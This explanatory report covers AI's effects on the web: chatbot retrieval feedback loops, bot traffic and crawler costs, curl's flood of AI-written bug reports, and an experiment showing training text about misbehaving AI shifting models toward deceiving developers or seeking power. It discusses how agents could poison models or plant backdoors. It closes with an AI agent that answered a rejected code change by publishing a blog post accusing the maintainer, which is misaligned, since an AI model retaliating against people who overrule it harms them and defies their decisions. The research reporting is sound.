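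This also narrows the dispute between the grooming and data-void explanations. A propagandist can find a void and fill it, or invent a story that creates one, and Alyukov and colleagues accept that some voids may be artificial. The remaining disagreement is about how often ordinary people ask questions that fall into these voids, which Alyukov and colleagues think is rare. The American Sunlight Project estimates that people in the European Union receive at least 500,000 "Russian-influenced" answers about Ukraine each month, but it calculated this figure by multiplying rough proxies, such as survey figures on chatbot use and the popularity of search terms. An answer influenced by a Russian source is also not necessarily false.

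The audits are weak evidence about training because chatbots that can search the web may find a Pravda page when someone asks a question, and a link to that page does not mean that any developer trained on it. To show that training had an effect, researchers would need to test models with search turned off and compare them with models trained without the network's articles. The sites mostly republish other people's text, so removing duplicates should eliminate much of their output from a training set, although translations may get through.

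### Chatbots that retrieve their own answers

Search gives each page an even larger share of a chatbot's source material than a data void does. A chatbot that answers from five or ten pages gets 10% to 20% of its material from each one. This helps explain why, in Druck and Smith's simulations, a single article based on a model's own answer could make later answers converge.

For example, the researchers repeatedly asked a model for the best streamers on the video site Twitch. At first, the names varied across its ten answers. In each of five rounds, an article based on one of the model's answers then replaced an original source. After the fifth round, all ten answers named the same people. One streamer who had been in half of the first answers was now in all ten, and another who had appeared often was gone.

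When articles based on their own answers were available, the models cited them 38.9% of the time, compared with 9.4% for other AI-written pages and 7.4% for human-written ones. This was partly because those articles answered the question more directly. Among sources with top scores for directness, organisation and relevance, the gap narrowed to 38.2% versus 13.3%. After the researchers accounted for quality, the models still cited articles based on their own answers more often, but AI authorship in general made no difference.

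Druck and Smith also checked the sources ChatGPT cited when answering their questions. In June 2026, a detector classified 42.7% of them as AI-written or mixed, up from 38.9% in January. The researchers could not tell how many of these pages repeated the chatbot's own earlier answers, so nobody knows how often this kind of collapse happens outside the simulations.

A blogger could unintentionally produce the simulated effect by asking a chatbot for the best video games and publishing the answer as an article, provided the page appears in search results. The study therefore comes closest to demonstrating that concentrated influence can arise without intent. The damage should also be easier to undo than a backdoor, because the chatbot no longer reads the page once the search engine stops returning it, whereas a model keeps what it learned in pretraining until further training removes it.

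### Text about misbehaving AI

Text might also influence a model by describing how AI systems behave. Many AIs in novels, news reports and research papers lie to their makers or resist being shut down. A model trained on these texts might learn that AI assistants act this way. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled test of this idea in *Alignment Pretraining*.

Researchers trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. The versions differed only in what their training text contained about AI. For two of them, other language models wrote millions of documents, including mock news stories, papers and science fiction, in which an AI faces a difficult choice and behaves either well or badly. These documents made up about 1% of the training text. For another version, the researchers removed most of the text about AI, along with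 stories about malevolent non-human minds.

The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of situations with two possible actions, one of which was bad, such as deceiving its developers or seeking power. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action before the model had any training as an assistant. The first column covers situations like those in the added documents, and the second covers situations the team had kept out of those documents.

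| Training text | Situations covered by the added documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The harmful effect was modest. Bad choices rose from 45% to 51% in the situations that the documents covered and did not rise in the others. With two options, random guessing would produce bad choices 50% of the time, so the rise could mean that the model was closer to guessing rather than that it had learned to prefer deception. Text about well-behaved AI had a much larger effect, which carried over to new situations.

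Ordinary text about AI seems to matter too, because removing it reduced bad choices by 14 to 18 points. This comparison may be the most relevant to the web, since people wrote much of that text for their own reasons. But the filter was broad and flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the reduction came from removing text about misbehaviour.

The results after training as an assistant were mixed. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI also did better than the ordinary one, possibly because examples of bad behaviour make such behaviour easier to train away. But when Tice and colleagues added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, some of the harm persisted.

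Training each version took about 20,000 hours on advanced chips, so the team trained only one of each and could not measure how much results vary by chance. The models chose between two written options, which is much simpler than acting as an agent, and they were too weak for a realistic test. The added documents contained about 13,000 times as many tokens as the 250 poisoned documents in the largest backdoor experiment.

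### Whether agents could poison a model by accident

These studies show that a model can learn a rare pattern from a few hundred documents, though none of them traced text from agents on the open web into a later model. Training works the same way whether a document's author was an attacker, a careless marketer or an agent doing its job.

Agents would produce documents suitable for poisoning without trying, though this is an inference. The documents would have to share an unusual cue and follow it with the same content. Independent mistakes would not produce this pattern, but copies of one model working on similar tasks might make the same mistake. If a model tends to invent a particular software command or expert, its copies could repeat the invention on hundreds of pages. Nobody else would have written about it, so a later model would learn about it only from those pages. Agents' posts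 on public wikis could add text of this kind.

Ordinary commercial publishing already comes close to this kind of poisoning. *DeGenTWeb* describes 18 linked advertising sites with invented authors. A model trained on those sites could plausibly learn to treat the authors as real people, though there is no evidence that any model has.

An accident of this sort would be more likely to teach a model a false fact than a dangerous behaviour. A harmful backdoor would require hundreds of documents showing the same harmful response to the same cue, and filters for near-copies might remove pages that similar. The most likely exception is a group of agents that publishes records of its own rule-breaking. Those records would provide examples of bad behaviour, but they could create a backdoor only if they also shared a cue that other text lacked.

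A general shift in behaviour, like the one Tice and colleagues measured, would need far more text. One percent of the web documents in a training set like *Olmo 3*'s is over 31 million documents. The Pravda network would take almost nine years to publish that many at its 2024 rate. People who write about AI misbehaviour are a more likely source of such text than agents, at least for now.

Agents could influence retrieval much more easily than training. If an agent published its answers as web pages and the same model later found them in a search, this would recreate the conditions of Druck and Smith's simulations. The agent would not need to publish hundreds of documents, and the pages could affect answers without entering a training set.

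## Automated traffic and the cost of keeping a website open

Every page a bot reads costs the site's owner money to deliver. On June 3, 2026, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote that bot traffic had exceeded human traffic for the "first time in the Internet's history" and credited the growth of AI agents, according to The Indian Express' *Do AI bots now outnumber humans online?* (2026). Cloudflare's public dashboard showed bots making about 57.5% of requests and people 42.5%.

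Cloudflare delivers pages for site owners and filters out attacks. In a company blog post, *Content Independence Day, one year on*, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear say that more than 20% of the web is behind Cloudflare's network. That gives the company a very large but incomplete sample of web traffic.

### What the 57% counts

A request is a message a program sends to a server to get one file. When a person opens a news article, the browser first requests the page, which is an HTML file, and then requests the images, scripts and fonts separately. A crawler that collects only text can request just the HTML file.

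Prince's figure covers only requests for HTML. The blog flyingpenguin, in *Cloudflare CEO is Lying to You About the Bot Traffic Jump*, pointed out that the same dashboard showed about two-thirds human traffic when set to include all traffic. Weiss (2026), in *Cloudflare Radar Special Report*, gave similar figures from inside Cloudflare for the first quarter of 2026, with automated traffic making up 30.5% of all web traffic but over 50% of HTML requests. The two measures are compatible if a person's page view triggers roughly three times as many requests as a bot's.

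The claim that bots had overtaken people for the first time is also doubtful. In its review of 2025, Cloudflare (2025) reported that people made about 43% of HTML requests at the start of that year, so bots of all kinds made about 57%. The bots' share then rose, fell to about 53% by December and was back at 57% in June 2026. Unless Cloudflare changed how it classifies traffic during that period, the announcement described a return to an earlier level.

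Thales, a French technology company that also sells protection from bots, has data covering a longer period. Thales' *Bots now make up nearly half of all internet traffic globally* (2024) reports that people still generated slightly more traffic than bots in 2023, and Thales (2026) reports that bots generated more than people in both 2024 and 2025.

| Source | What it counted | Period | Automated share |
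|---|---|---|---|
| Thales | Web traffic | 2023 | 49.6% |
| Thales | Web traffic | 2024 | 51% |
| Thales | Web traffic | 2025 | More than 53% |
| Cloudflare | Requests for HTML pages | Start of 2025 | About 57% |
| Cloudflare | Requests for HTML pages | December 2025 | About 53% |
| Weiss | All web traffic | Early 2026 | 30.5% |
| The Indian Express | Requests for HTML pages | June 2026 | 57.5% |

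HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) gives growth rates but not automated traffic's share of the total. Among the firm's customers, automated traffic grew by 23.5% in 2025, about eight times as fast as human traffic, which grew by 3.1%. If the two started out equal, a year of growth at those rates would raise the automated share to about 54.5%.

These percentages count requests, not people or their attention. Someone who watches a film for two hours may request one HTML page. A podcast panelist in IBM's *The web's top user?* gives the example of a research agent that may run 20 searches to answer one person's question. All of those searches count as bot traffic, although a person wanted the answer. By time spent, people are still the main users of the web.

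Sites cannot always tell whether a request comes from a person or a bot. Most well-behaved bots announce a name, such as GPTBot for OpenAI's training crawler, and a site can check whether the request came from an address that the company uses. HUMAN Security found that many requests claiming to come from ChatGPT, Mistral or Perplexity did not come from those companies' systems. For other requests, detection firms look at behaviour, such as how fast a visitor moves through a site or whether it runs the page's scripts, but some bots imitate browsers and pass as people.

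The three firms have a commercial interest in reporting large numbers. *Bots now outnumber human traffic on the web* (Brady, 2026) reports that Prince wants AI companies to pay for bot traffic. Cloudflare sells the tools for charging them. TechSpot's *Cloudflare says humans could become a "rounding error"* (2026) reports that Cloudflare's finance chief predicted on an August earnings call that bots could generate 1,000 times more traffic and turn people into a "rounding error". This interest may explain why the company publicised the HTML share instead of the lower one, though it doesn't make the measurements false.

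### Training, search and agents

Most bots do work unrelated to AI, such as indexing pages for search engines, checking whether sites are working, comparing prices, sending spam or trying stolen passwords. In Weiss's figures, AI crawlers made up 21.8% of bot traffic, or under 7% of all web traffic. Cloudflare found that in 2025 AI bots together made an average of 4.2% of HTML requests, slightly fewer than Google's main crawler, Googlebot.

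HUMAN Security divides AI traffic into three types. One type, which it calls "scrapers," fetches current information, such as a price or a news story, for an AI product to use immediately.

| Type of AI traffic | January 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training crawlers | About 90% | 74% |
| Scrapers | About 10% | 24% |
| Agents and agentic browsers | Close to zero | 1.7% |

Agent traffic grew about eightyfold (7,851%) in a year but still reached only 1.7% of AI traffic. The agents were mostly shopping for their users, with over three-quarters of their activity on product and search pages and 2.3% on checkout pages.

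HUMAN Security's figure of 67.5% for training crawlers over the whole year is probably too high. In its list of individual bots, the OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic crawlers that gather training text add up to only 44.5%. The larger figure is possible only if it includes OAI-SearchBot, which finds pages for ChatGPT's search and made 19.5% of AI requests. Another 31.8% came from ChatGPT-User, which opens pages when a person asks ChatGPT something.

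Cloudflare's data show a much larger share of AI traffic collecting training data than HUMAN Security's do. At their 2025 peak, requests for training outnumbered requests made to answer a user's question by 32 to 1, although the latter grew 21-fold during the year. Weiss puts training at 89.3% of AI crawling in early 2026. HUMAN Security's figures probably differ because of the kinds of customers it has. Over 95% of the AI traffic it recorded went to shops, media companies and travel sites, which people often ask chatbots about.

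Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear attribute 52% of crawler requests in June 2026 to training, up from 22% in spring 2025. Their training figure includes mixed-use crawlers, which made over 36% of the requests. Googlebot, for example, collects pages for both Google's search engine and its AI models, and a site owner cannot tell which purpose a visit serves.

These sources all suggest that AI traffic comes mainly from companies collecting text and answering users. Rogue agents, such as those that sent requests to a university site in 2026, are almost certainly too few to noticeably affect totals this large.

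### What crawlers cost Wikipedia

The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia and the media library Wikimedia Commons, has published an unusually detailed account of the burden. In *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*, Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto (2025) reported that the bandwidth used for downloading images, videos and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024. They attributed most of the growth to programs that copy the 144 million files on Commons for AI models. The 50% covers only media files, though the Foundation's staff have since also quoted it as growth in bandwidth generally.

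Bots made about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most expensive traffic. The reason is caching. Wikimedia has two main data centres and five smaller caching centres, according to the slides of Petrillo and Müller, in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*. A request for an article is handled as follows:

1. The request goes to the nearest centre.
2. If that centre has a recent copy of the article, or cache, it sends the copy and the main servers do nothing.
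3. If it has no copy, it forwards the request to a main data centre, which finds the page and sends it back.
4. The nearby centre keeps a copy for the next reader.

Caching works well for people because they tend to want the same pages at the same time. A crawler requests pages in bulk, including many that nobody has opened for months, so its requests reach the main servers much more often.

Bots' requests would need to miss the caches only about 3.4 times as often as people's to produce Wikimedia's figures. Suppose 1,000 requests arrive, 650 from people and 350 from bots, and the caches have no copy for 5% of the people's requests and 17% of the bots'. The main servers then handle about 33 requests from people and 60 from bots, so bots cause 65% of the resource-intensive work. The 5% and 17% rates are invented, but any pair with the same ratio would give the same result.

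The Foundation's engineers discovered the imbalance while moving their systems. A normal browser runs the scripts on a page, but only a fraction of the expensive traffic did. This test would miss bots that run scripts, which is one reason to read 65% as a minimum.

Mueller and colleagues illustrate the risk with the death of Jimmy Carter in December 2024. His English Wikipedia page had 2.8 million views in a day, which the servers could handle. But many visitors also played a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan, and network traffic doubled. For about an hour, a few of Wikimedia's internet connections were full and pages loaded slowly for some readers. People caused that surge, but crawlers had raised the everyday load, which left less capacity to absorb it.

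An editor at *The Signpost*, Wikipedia's community newspaper, argued that the Foundation was partly responsible. The Foundation offers bulk copies of Wikipedia's text, but it had not offered a public bulk copy of Commons media for over a decade, so anyone who wanted all of it had to download it file by file. Mueller replied that crawlers also take text that is available in bulk, because their operators prefer one tool that works on every site. Both points seem right. A bulk copy would help considerate users, but it would not stop a crawler that follows every link it finds, including links into Wikimedia's bug tracker and code review system.

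The Foundation now asks robot operators to keep media downloads below 25 megabits a second, or about 270 gigabytes a day. At that speed, a complete copy of Commons would take more than four years if the average file were 3 megabytes. The Foundation's guiding principles support the right to copy a whole project and start a rival version, but a limit like this makes that much harder.

The bots have also become harder to recognise. Wikipedia's human traffic seemed to rise in May and June 2025, with much of the increase coming from Brazil. heise online's *Wikipedia* reports that the Foundation, after improving its detection, concluded that many of these visitors were bots built to look like people. The corrected figures showed about 8% fewer human visits than a year earlier.

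Many disguised bots use residential proxies, which route requests through devices in people's homes so that websites see ordinary household connections. The devices' owners may not know this is happening. The abstract of a Wikimedia engineer's talk, *Dr Strangebot, or how I learned not to worry* (Wikimedia Phabricator, 2026), gives the example of a smart plug generating 30 gigabytes of traffic.

Wikipedia has stayed open throughout, but it has lost money and engineers' time to automated traffic. About 40 engineers keep the sites running, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Responsible Use of Infrastructure*, and few other noncommercial sites have that many.

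### Sites with fewer engineers

According to *AI crawlers are making even the most generous websites miserable*, in the newsletter readprocessor, OpenAI's crawlers visited the online shop of Triplegangers, a company that sells 3D models, so often in January 2025 that the shop went offline. The Linux news site LWN.net slowed down for all its readers that month. heise online's *AI scrapers strain Wikipedia* compares the effect to a denial-of-service attack, in which many computers flood a server to make it unusable. The crawlers caused the same problem for server owners, although they were not meant to.

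Open-source projects are especially exposed to automated traffic. Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) names the code host SourceHut among the projects that struggled. A code host typically has a separate address for every past version of every file and for every comparison between versions, and its server may have to build each page on request. A small project can therefore have millions of addresses that almost no person visits and no cache holds.

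Automated traffic also strains research collections. Matt Miller, co-director of the Semantic Lab at the Pratt Institute in New York, analyzed disguised bots that sent nearly a million requests a day, or about 11 a second, to the lab's database of linked records, according to the institute. A large company would hardly notice that load, but it can overwhelm a server built for a few scholars.

These are individual cases, mostly reported by the people affected, and nobody has counted how many sites have gone offline because of AI crawlers. It is also hard to prove who sent the requests, because crawlers can disguise themselves. The cases do show that a service can fail, which is the last step of the infrastructure chain, without any autonomous agents being involved. The volunteers who run such sites may also receive large numbers of machine-written submissions, which use up people's time more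 than bandwidth.

### Blocking, charging and identifying bots

The oldest defence is robots.txt, a file in which a site owner lists the crawlers that should stay away and the pages they should not visit. The file is only a request and cannot block a crawler. Petrillo and Müller report that some crawlers ignore it and evade limits on how often they may visit. They also found that several teams at one large company may each collect the same data without knowing about the others.

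Some measures only redirect crawlers. Many pages contain a tag that gives the preferred address for their content, and Cloudflare can send verified AI crawlers to that address so that they collect fewer outdated copies. Outright blocking is more common. Since mid-2025, Cloudflare has blocked AI training crawlers by default on domains that newly join its network, unless the owner chooses otherwise.

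**Challenge pages** appear before the page a visitor wanted and test whether the visitor is a person with a normal browser. Some ask the visitor to solve a puzzle. Others make the browser do a calculation, a method called proof of work. If the calculation takes one second, a reader barely notices it, but a crawler that wants a million pages needs about 278 hours of processor time. That costs about $14 at an assumed price of five cents an hour. Proof of work can slow down crude bots, but a company that spends billions on computing can easily afford it. The calculation also takes longer on an old phone than on a new computer.

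Charging crawlers would compensate site owners for the load. Prince expects the web to become "pay to crawl", but The Decoder's *Cloudflare CEO says the web's future is "pay to crawl"* notes that the platform Cloudflare launched for this in 2025 has not caught on. Direct contracts have done better. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023, though they concede licensing is unlikely to replace all the income publishers have lost. Charging also works only on crawlers that identify themselves, which gives the operators of other crawlers a reason to keep hiding them.

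**Signed agents** identify themselves with cryptography. The operator signs each request with a secret key, and the website checks the signature with the matching public key. Nobody else can produce a valid signature, so a bot can't pass itself off as another operator's. The signature doesn't show whether the bot will behave well. If sites rejected all unsigned programs, they would also shut out small archives and researchers who had not registered.

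In a proof-of-personhood system, a trusted body checks that someone is a real individual and issues a digital credential, which the person can show to websites without giving a name. A person could still lend the credential to an agent, and anyone who cannot or will not obtain one loses access to sites that require it. Requiring a credential would be a drastic change for Wikipedia, which lets anybody read without an account.

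All of these methods sometimes obstruct real visitors. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites a University of Bamberg study in which detection systems wrongly imposed "soft blocks", restrictions short of a full refusal, on 7% to 15% of real traffic. Rates on other sites may be very different, but residential proxies make mistakes more likely everywhere. According to a project page on MediaWiki, the website for Wikipedia's software, measures against bots using home connections can also affect legitimate users.

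Crawlers slow pages or make them fail when a site does nothing, and they prompt defenses that wrongly block some readers. Site owners can reverse a bad block within minutes if they learn about it, but blocked readers often have no way to tell them.

### Less open text to train on

Blocking crawlers to reduce the load on websites also affects AI training data. If sites with good human writing block crawlers, developers have less of that writing to train on, and the text still available to them is more likely to be machine-written.

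Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) measured the early stages of websites closing to AI crawlers in *Consent in Crisis*, an audit of 14,000 web domains that supply common training sets. Within a year, robots.txt files had closed about 5% of the text in C4, a widely used collection, to these crawlers, and 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. When the researchers also counted terms of service, sites restricted crawling for 45% of C4's text.

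The gap between 5% and 28% matters most for fresh text. C4 comes from a 2019 crawl, and much of it consists of pages that nobody has updated since. Accurate text about recent events has to come from sites that still publish, and those sites closed to crawlers far more often.

Later figures suggest that restrictions have continued, but they do not update the 28%. In 2025, Cloudflare examined the robots.txt files of the 10,000 most popular domains. The bots that owners most often excluded from their entire site were AI crawlers, including GPTBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot and Common Crawl's CCBot. Owners rarely excluded Googlebot completely, since that would remove them from Google's search results. Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear estimate that this gives Google access to about twice as much information as other leading AI companies. Cloudflare, which competes with Google in cloud services, wants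 companies to stop using the same crawler for search and AI.

Developers who work in the open lose the most when websites block CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler. Common Crawl supplied most of the text for *Olmo 3*, and universities that cannot afford licences depend on it. A large company can pay a publisher, use its own crawler or take text from its own services. An unscrupulous company can ignore robots.txt and use residential proxies, so the rules mainly keep text from developers who follow them.

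Restrictions on crawling change the mix of human and AI text that a compliant crawler finds, though developers keep the text they already have from old crawls or licences. Suppose such a crawler could once collect 1,000 new pages, 350 of them written by AI, the share that Bestvater and colleagues estimated for pages published since ChatGPT. If 28% of the human pages block it but only 5% of the AI pages do, 468 human and about 333 AI pages remain, and the AI share rises from 35% to 42% with no new pages published. These blocking rates are assumptions, but sites full of machine-written articles exist mainly to attract visitors and have little reason to block any crawler.

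Site owners have a financial reason to keep restricting access. Cloudflare compares how many pages a company's bots fetch with how many visitors its services send back. Google's ratio ranged from about 3 to 30 pages per visitor in 2025. OpenAI's peaked at 3,700, and Anthropic's was mostly between 25,000 and 100,000 in the second half of the year. The ratio somewhat overstates the imbalance because it leaves out visitors whose app or browser doesn't report where they came from. Even so, a publisher that once accepted crawlers in exchange for readers now gets very few readers from most AI companies. Weiss and colleagues report that human traffic fell by as much as 40% in less than a year in some of the most heavily crawled categories, though they do not show that crawling caused the fall.

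If an owner closes a site and later reopens it, a new crawl would collect whatever is still there. It would not recover pages the owner had changed or deleted in the meantime, or include articles a publisher never commissioned because it had run out of money.

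## Volunteer projects flooded with machine-written submissions

Anyone can report a flaw in open-source software, propose a change to its code or write a Wikipedia article. A project's maintainers, the people who decide what goes into it, are often volunteers and have to check these submissions. AI has made submissions much quicker to write, which adds to the maintainers' work.

The best-documented case is curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg (2026) writes in *curl up 2026 summary* that phones, cars, televisions and servers contain perhaps thirty billion copies of it. Stenberg founded the project almost thirty years ago and works on it full time. Companies that build curl into their products depend on him and a small team to repair it. In 2025 the security team consisted of Stenberg and six people who worked on curl part time.

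### Paid reports and "AI slop"

In April 2019 curl started a bug bounty, a programme that pays people who report security flaws. Over the next five and a half years the project received 477 reports, fewer than two a week, and the team confirmed 73 of them (15%), according to Stenberg's *curl bug-bounty stats* (2024). The average award was $1,220.

Stenberg (2025) wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* that only about 5% of that year's reports had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities by early July. He classified about 20% of them as "AI slop", his term for worthless machine-written reports. Removing this slop would have raised the genuine share only to about 6%, so it cannot account for most of the drop in that share. The other bad reports came from people who did not use AI or who hid their use of it better. Stenberg often suspected AI but could not prove it.

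The bounty gave people a reason to submit reports that would probably be rejected, since even a 1% chance of the average award was worth about $12, a good return on a few minutes with a chatbot. Stenberg also thought many reporters sincerely believed they were helping. He added a form that required them to declare any use of AI, but according to LWN, people stopped admitting to it after three or four reports. Bans failed because a banned reporter could open a new account the next day, and public shaming helped only a little.

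In one week of December 2025, the curl team received twelve reports through its reporting platform, HackerOne, and confirmed none of them. Stenberg wrote in his weekly email, *[Daniel's week] December 20, 2025*, that he felt he had done nothing that week except deal with the reports. He ended curl's bug bounty on January 31, 2026. By then it had paid out over $100,000 and produced 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg's *The end of the curl bug-bounty*.

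### The review queue

Stenberg estimated in 2025 that every report occupied three or four people for 30 minutes to three hours each, a total of 1.5 to 12 hours of work. Assuming 3.5 hours per report, the team spends about 23 hours checking reports for every vulnerability it confirms when 15% of reports are genuine, and 70 hours when 5% are.

Suppose that *a* reports arrive each week and the team can finish *r* of them. If *a* is larger than *r*, the backlog after *t* weeks is

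B(t) = B(0) + (a − r)t.

By May 2026, curl was receiving more than one report a day. Seven reports a week would take about 25 hours to check. A team that could check only five of the seven each week would have 104 unchecked reports after a year.

A team that can only just keep up also tends to build up a backlog, because reports arrive irregularly. In a simple queueing model with random arrival and review times, the average number of reports waiting or under review is a/(r − a), where a is the rate at which reports arrive and r is the rate at which the team can review them. The table applies this formula to seven reports a week.

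| Reports the team can finish in a week | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|
| 14 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.3 |
| 8 | 7 |
| 7.5 | 14 |
| 7 or fewer | Grows without limit |

When a team's capacity falls from 14 reports to 10, its backlog grows by about one report, but when capacity falls from 8 to 7.5, the backlog grows by seven. If a team is already near its limit, one member's illness can make the backlog much longer.

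AI has raised the number of reports much faster than the capacity to check them. Eight reports arrived in one week of July 2025. At 3.5 hours per review, the team would have needed 28 hours to check them. One person could have produced all eight with a chatbot in 40 minutes, assuming five minutes per report, which is a guess. Maintainers can save time by reading less carefully, but then they may dismiss a real vulnerability.

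### After the payments ended

Ending the payments did not reduce the number of reports. Stenberg explained in *curl security moves again* (2026) that the project briefly accepted reports on GitHub, where it develops its code, then returned to HackerOne on March 1, still without rewards. In April he found that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, but 15% to 16% of them were now genuine, and he declared the slop problem over in *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026). Almost every report still showed signs of AI use.

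| Period | Reports | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to October 2024 | 477, fewer than two a week | 15% |
| First half of 2025 | About two a week | About 5% |
| One week in December 2025 | 12 | None |
| Spring 2026 | More than one a day by May | 15% to 16% |
| First week of August 2026 | 7 | 14% (one report) |

The end of curl's bounty may have discouraged some of the worst reporters, but better AI tools more likely explain the rise in quality. Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in an informal poll that they saw the same trend, which the end of curl's bounty could not have caused in their projects.

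The better reports created more work than the slop had. Under the old bounty, the team confirmed about one vulnerability a month. At one report a day, with 15% genuine, it would confirm four or five. For each of these, someone has to write a fix, work out when the flaw entered the code and publish an advisory, so the assumed 3.5 hours per report is probably too low for 2026. In May, Stenberg wrote that his wife had voiced concern about his working hours for the first time.

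The curl team can't ignore minor flaws either. Known vulnerabilities receive a number in a public catalogue called CVE, and the team assigns the numbers for its own code. If it refuses to number a real vulnerability, the reporter can appeal and someone else will assign the number.

In July 2026 the curl maintainers stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month, as Stenberg (2026) announced in *curl summer of bliss*. They expected many postponed reports when they reopened. The first came within 30 minutes, but only seven arrived that week, according to *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*. That was close to the rate before the break, so most of the roughly 30 reports that would have come in July did not arrive immediately. *What the bliss taught us* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how the maintainers felt relieved within days and caught up on neglected work. Stenberg did not yet know whether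 attackers had benefited.

The relief ended by early September, when the team again had an "extensive queue" (*[Daniel's week] September 5, 2026*). Most of the reports came from Aisle, a company that uses AI to search code for flaws. On October 26 the project began to require that people report flaws of low or medium severity in public, so that outsiders could help assess and fix them. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* and related posts, Stenberg concedes that attackers will also see these flaws before a fix is released. He accepted this risk because the key maintainers were close to the limit of what they could manage.

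The public reports could also end up in training data. Maintainers check and label each one, but a crawler may drop the label that marks a claimed vulnerability as false.

### AI tools on the maintainers' side

Optimists about AI in open source reply that it also helps maintainers find and repair flaws. Curl provides strong evidence that it helps find them. In October 2025 the curl team finished checking 809 possible problems from two AI tools, ZeroPath and Aisle. About 15% were real, which makes roughly 120 repairs, according to *[Daniel's week] October 17, 2025*. Two months later, when slop was still arriving, *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025* recorded that AI-powered tools had found all three vulnerabilities the project was about to announce. By May 2026 such tools had led to 200 to 300 repairs.

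The maintainers also use AI to review proposed code changes. Stenberg writes that these reviews regularly catch mistakes that would otherwise have gone into curl. The AI reviews supplement the human reviews without replacing them.

Results from the newest models were mixed. In May, Stenberg received a scan by Mythos, a model that Anthropic had at first withheld from the public because of its skill at finding security flaws. The scan listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but the team accepted only one, of low severity. Stenberg called the excitement about the model mostly marketing. In September, however, a researcher at Anthropic used the company's new OSS Scanner to find a flaw in curl that the project rated as high severity, only the third since 2021. A malicious server could use the flaw to run code on a computer that uploaded data to it, although Stenberg considers the necessary conditions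 extremely difficult to meet.

In November the same service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. The team confirmed five, classified 36 as ordinary bugs, and found that three were not bugs. The last report was completely wrong, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it described.

AI was less useful for repairs. Some of the suggested patches were almost right, but more often a person had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. Eleven of the 41 real problems were still open when Stenberg described the scan. The part of the work that overloads the team is judging whether a bug is a vulnerability and how serious it is. Stenberg says AI tools are poor at this, though he finds human reporters bad at it too.

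It also matters who controls the pace of reports. The maintainers had asked for the November scan, and Stenberg passed the findings on to his colleagues over several days to soften the impact. The maintainers have no such control when strangers run similar tools and send in the results. AI has probably made curl's users safer, since hundreds of flaws are gone, but handling the reports has taken up the maintainers' time.

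The companies that benefit from the free work have contributed little extra. Customers with paid support contracts kept full service during the July pause, which gave other commercial users a reason to sign up, but none did. Stenberg concluded that they were not worried. They may also have expected that work to resume in August, as it did.

### Wikipedia and Stack Overflow

A chatbot can write a plausible Wikipedia article in less time than an editor needs to look up its references. In August 2025, editors of the English edition adopted a rule that lets administrators delete an article immediately if a language model wrote it and nobody appears to have reviewed it. Deletion otherwise often requires a discussion that lasts about a week. Administrators need concrete evidence to use the rule, such as a leftover sentence in which the chatbot addresses its user or references to publications that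 do not exist. They cannot use it just because the prose sounds like a chatbot's.

This rule raises *r* by making the worst articles quicker to reject. It doesn't catch articles whose authors have removed the obvious signs of AI writing. It also doesn't apply to AI text that somebody has properly checked, which is sensible for an encyclopedia where accuracy matters most.

*The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024) reports that a detector flagged over 5% of new English Wikipedia articles when set to flag 1% of articles from before ChatGPT. Many of the flagged articles promoted their writers' businesses or took one side in a controversy. People wrote articles for these reasons long before chatbots existed, and editors deleted them. Any that editors miss can end up in AI training data.

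Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, received too many machine-written answers after ChatGPT came out in 2022. Within days, its moderators banned answers written with ChatGPT because people could produce them in seconds and they were often wrong. Meanwhile, programmers began to ask chatbots their questions, and new questions on the site fell from around 200,000 a month at its height to a few thousand a month by the end of 2025.

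Part of this decline had other causes. Activity was already falling before ChatGPT, the site had answered many common questions, and its strict moderation put off newcomers. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) estimates ChatGPT's effect by comparing Stack Overflow with Russian and Chinese equivalents, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where it was less useful. The paper estimates that ChatGPT had reduced activity on Stack Overflow by about 25% relative to those sites within six months. This estimate does not cover the much larger fall since then.

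For training data, the loss of questions that people now ask chatbots instead of posting publicly may matter more than the banned answers. Other people can correct a public answer about a new programming tool and any developer can collect it, whereas only the company that runs a chatbot keeps a record of its private conversations.

### The agent that attacked a Matplotlib maintainer

In the curl reports, a person typically used AI and then decided to submit the result. In February 2026, however, an agent used its own account to submit code to Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Simon Willison (2026) recounts in his blog entry *12th February 2026* that the agent proposed a small change to make the library faster. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and linked to it in the discussion.

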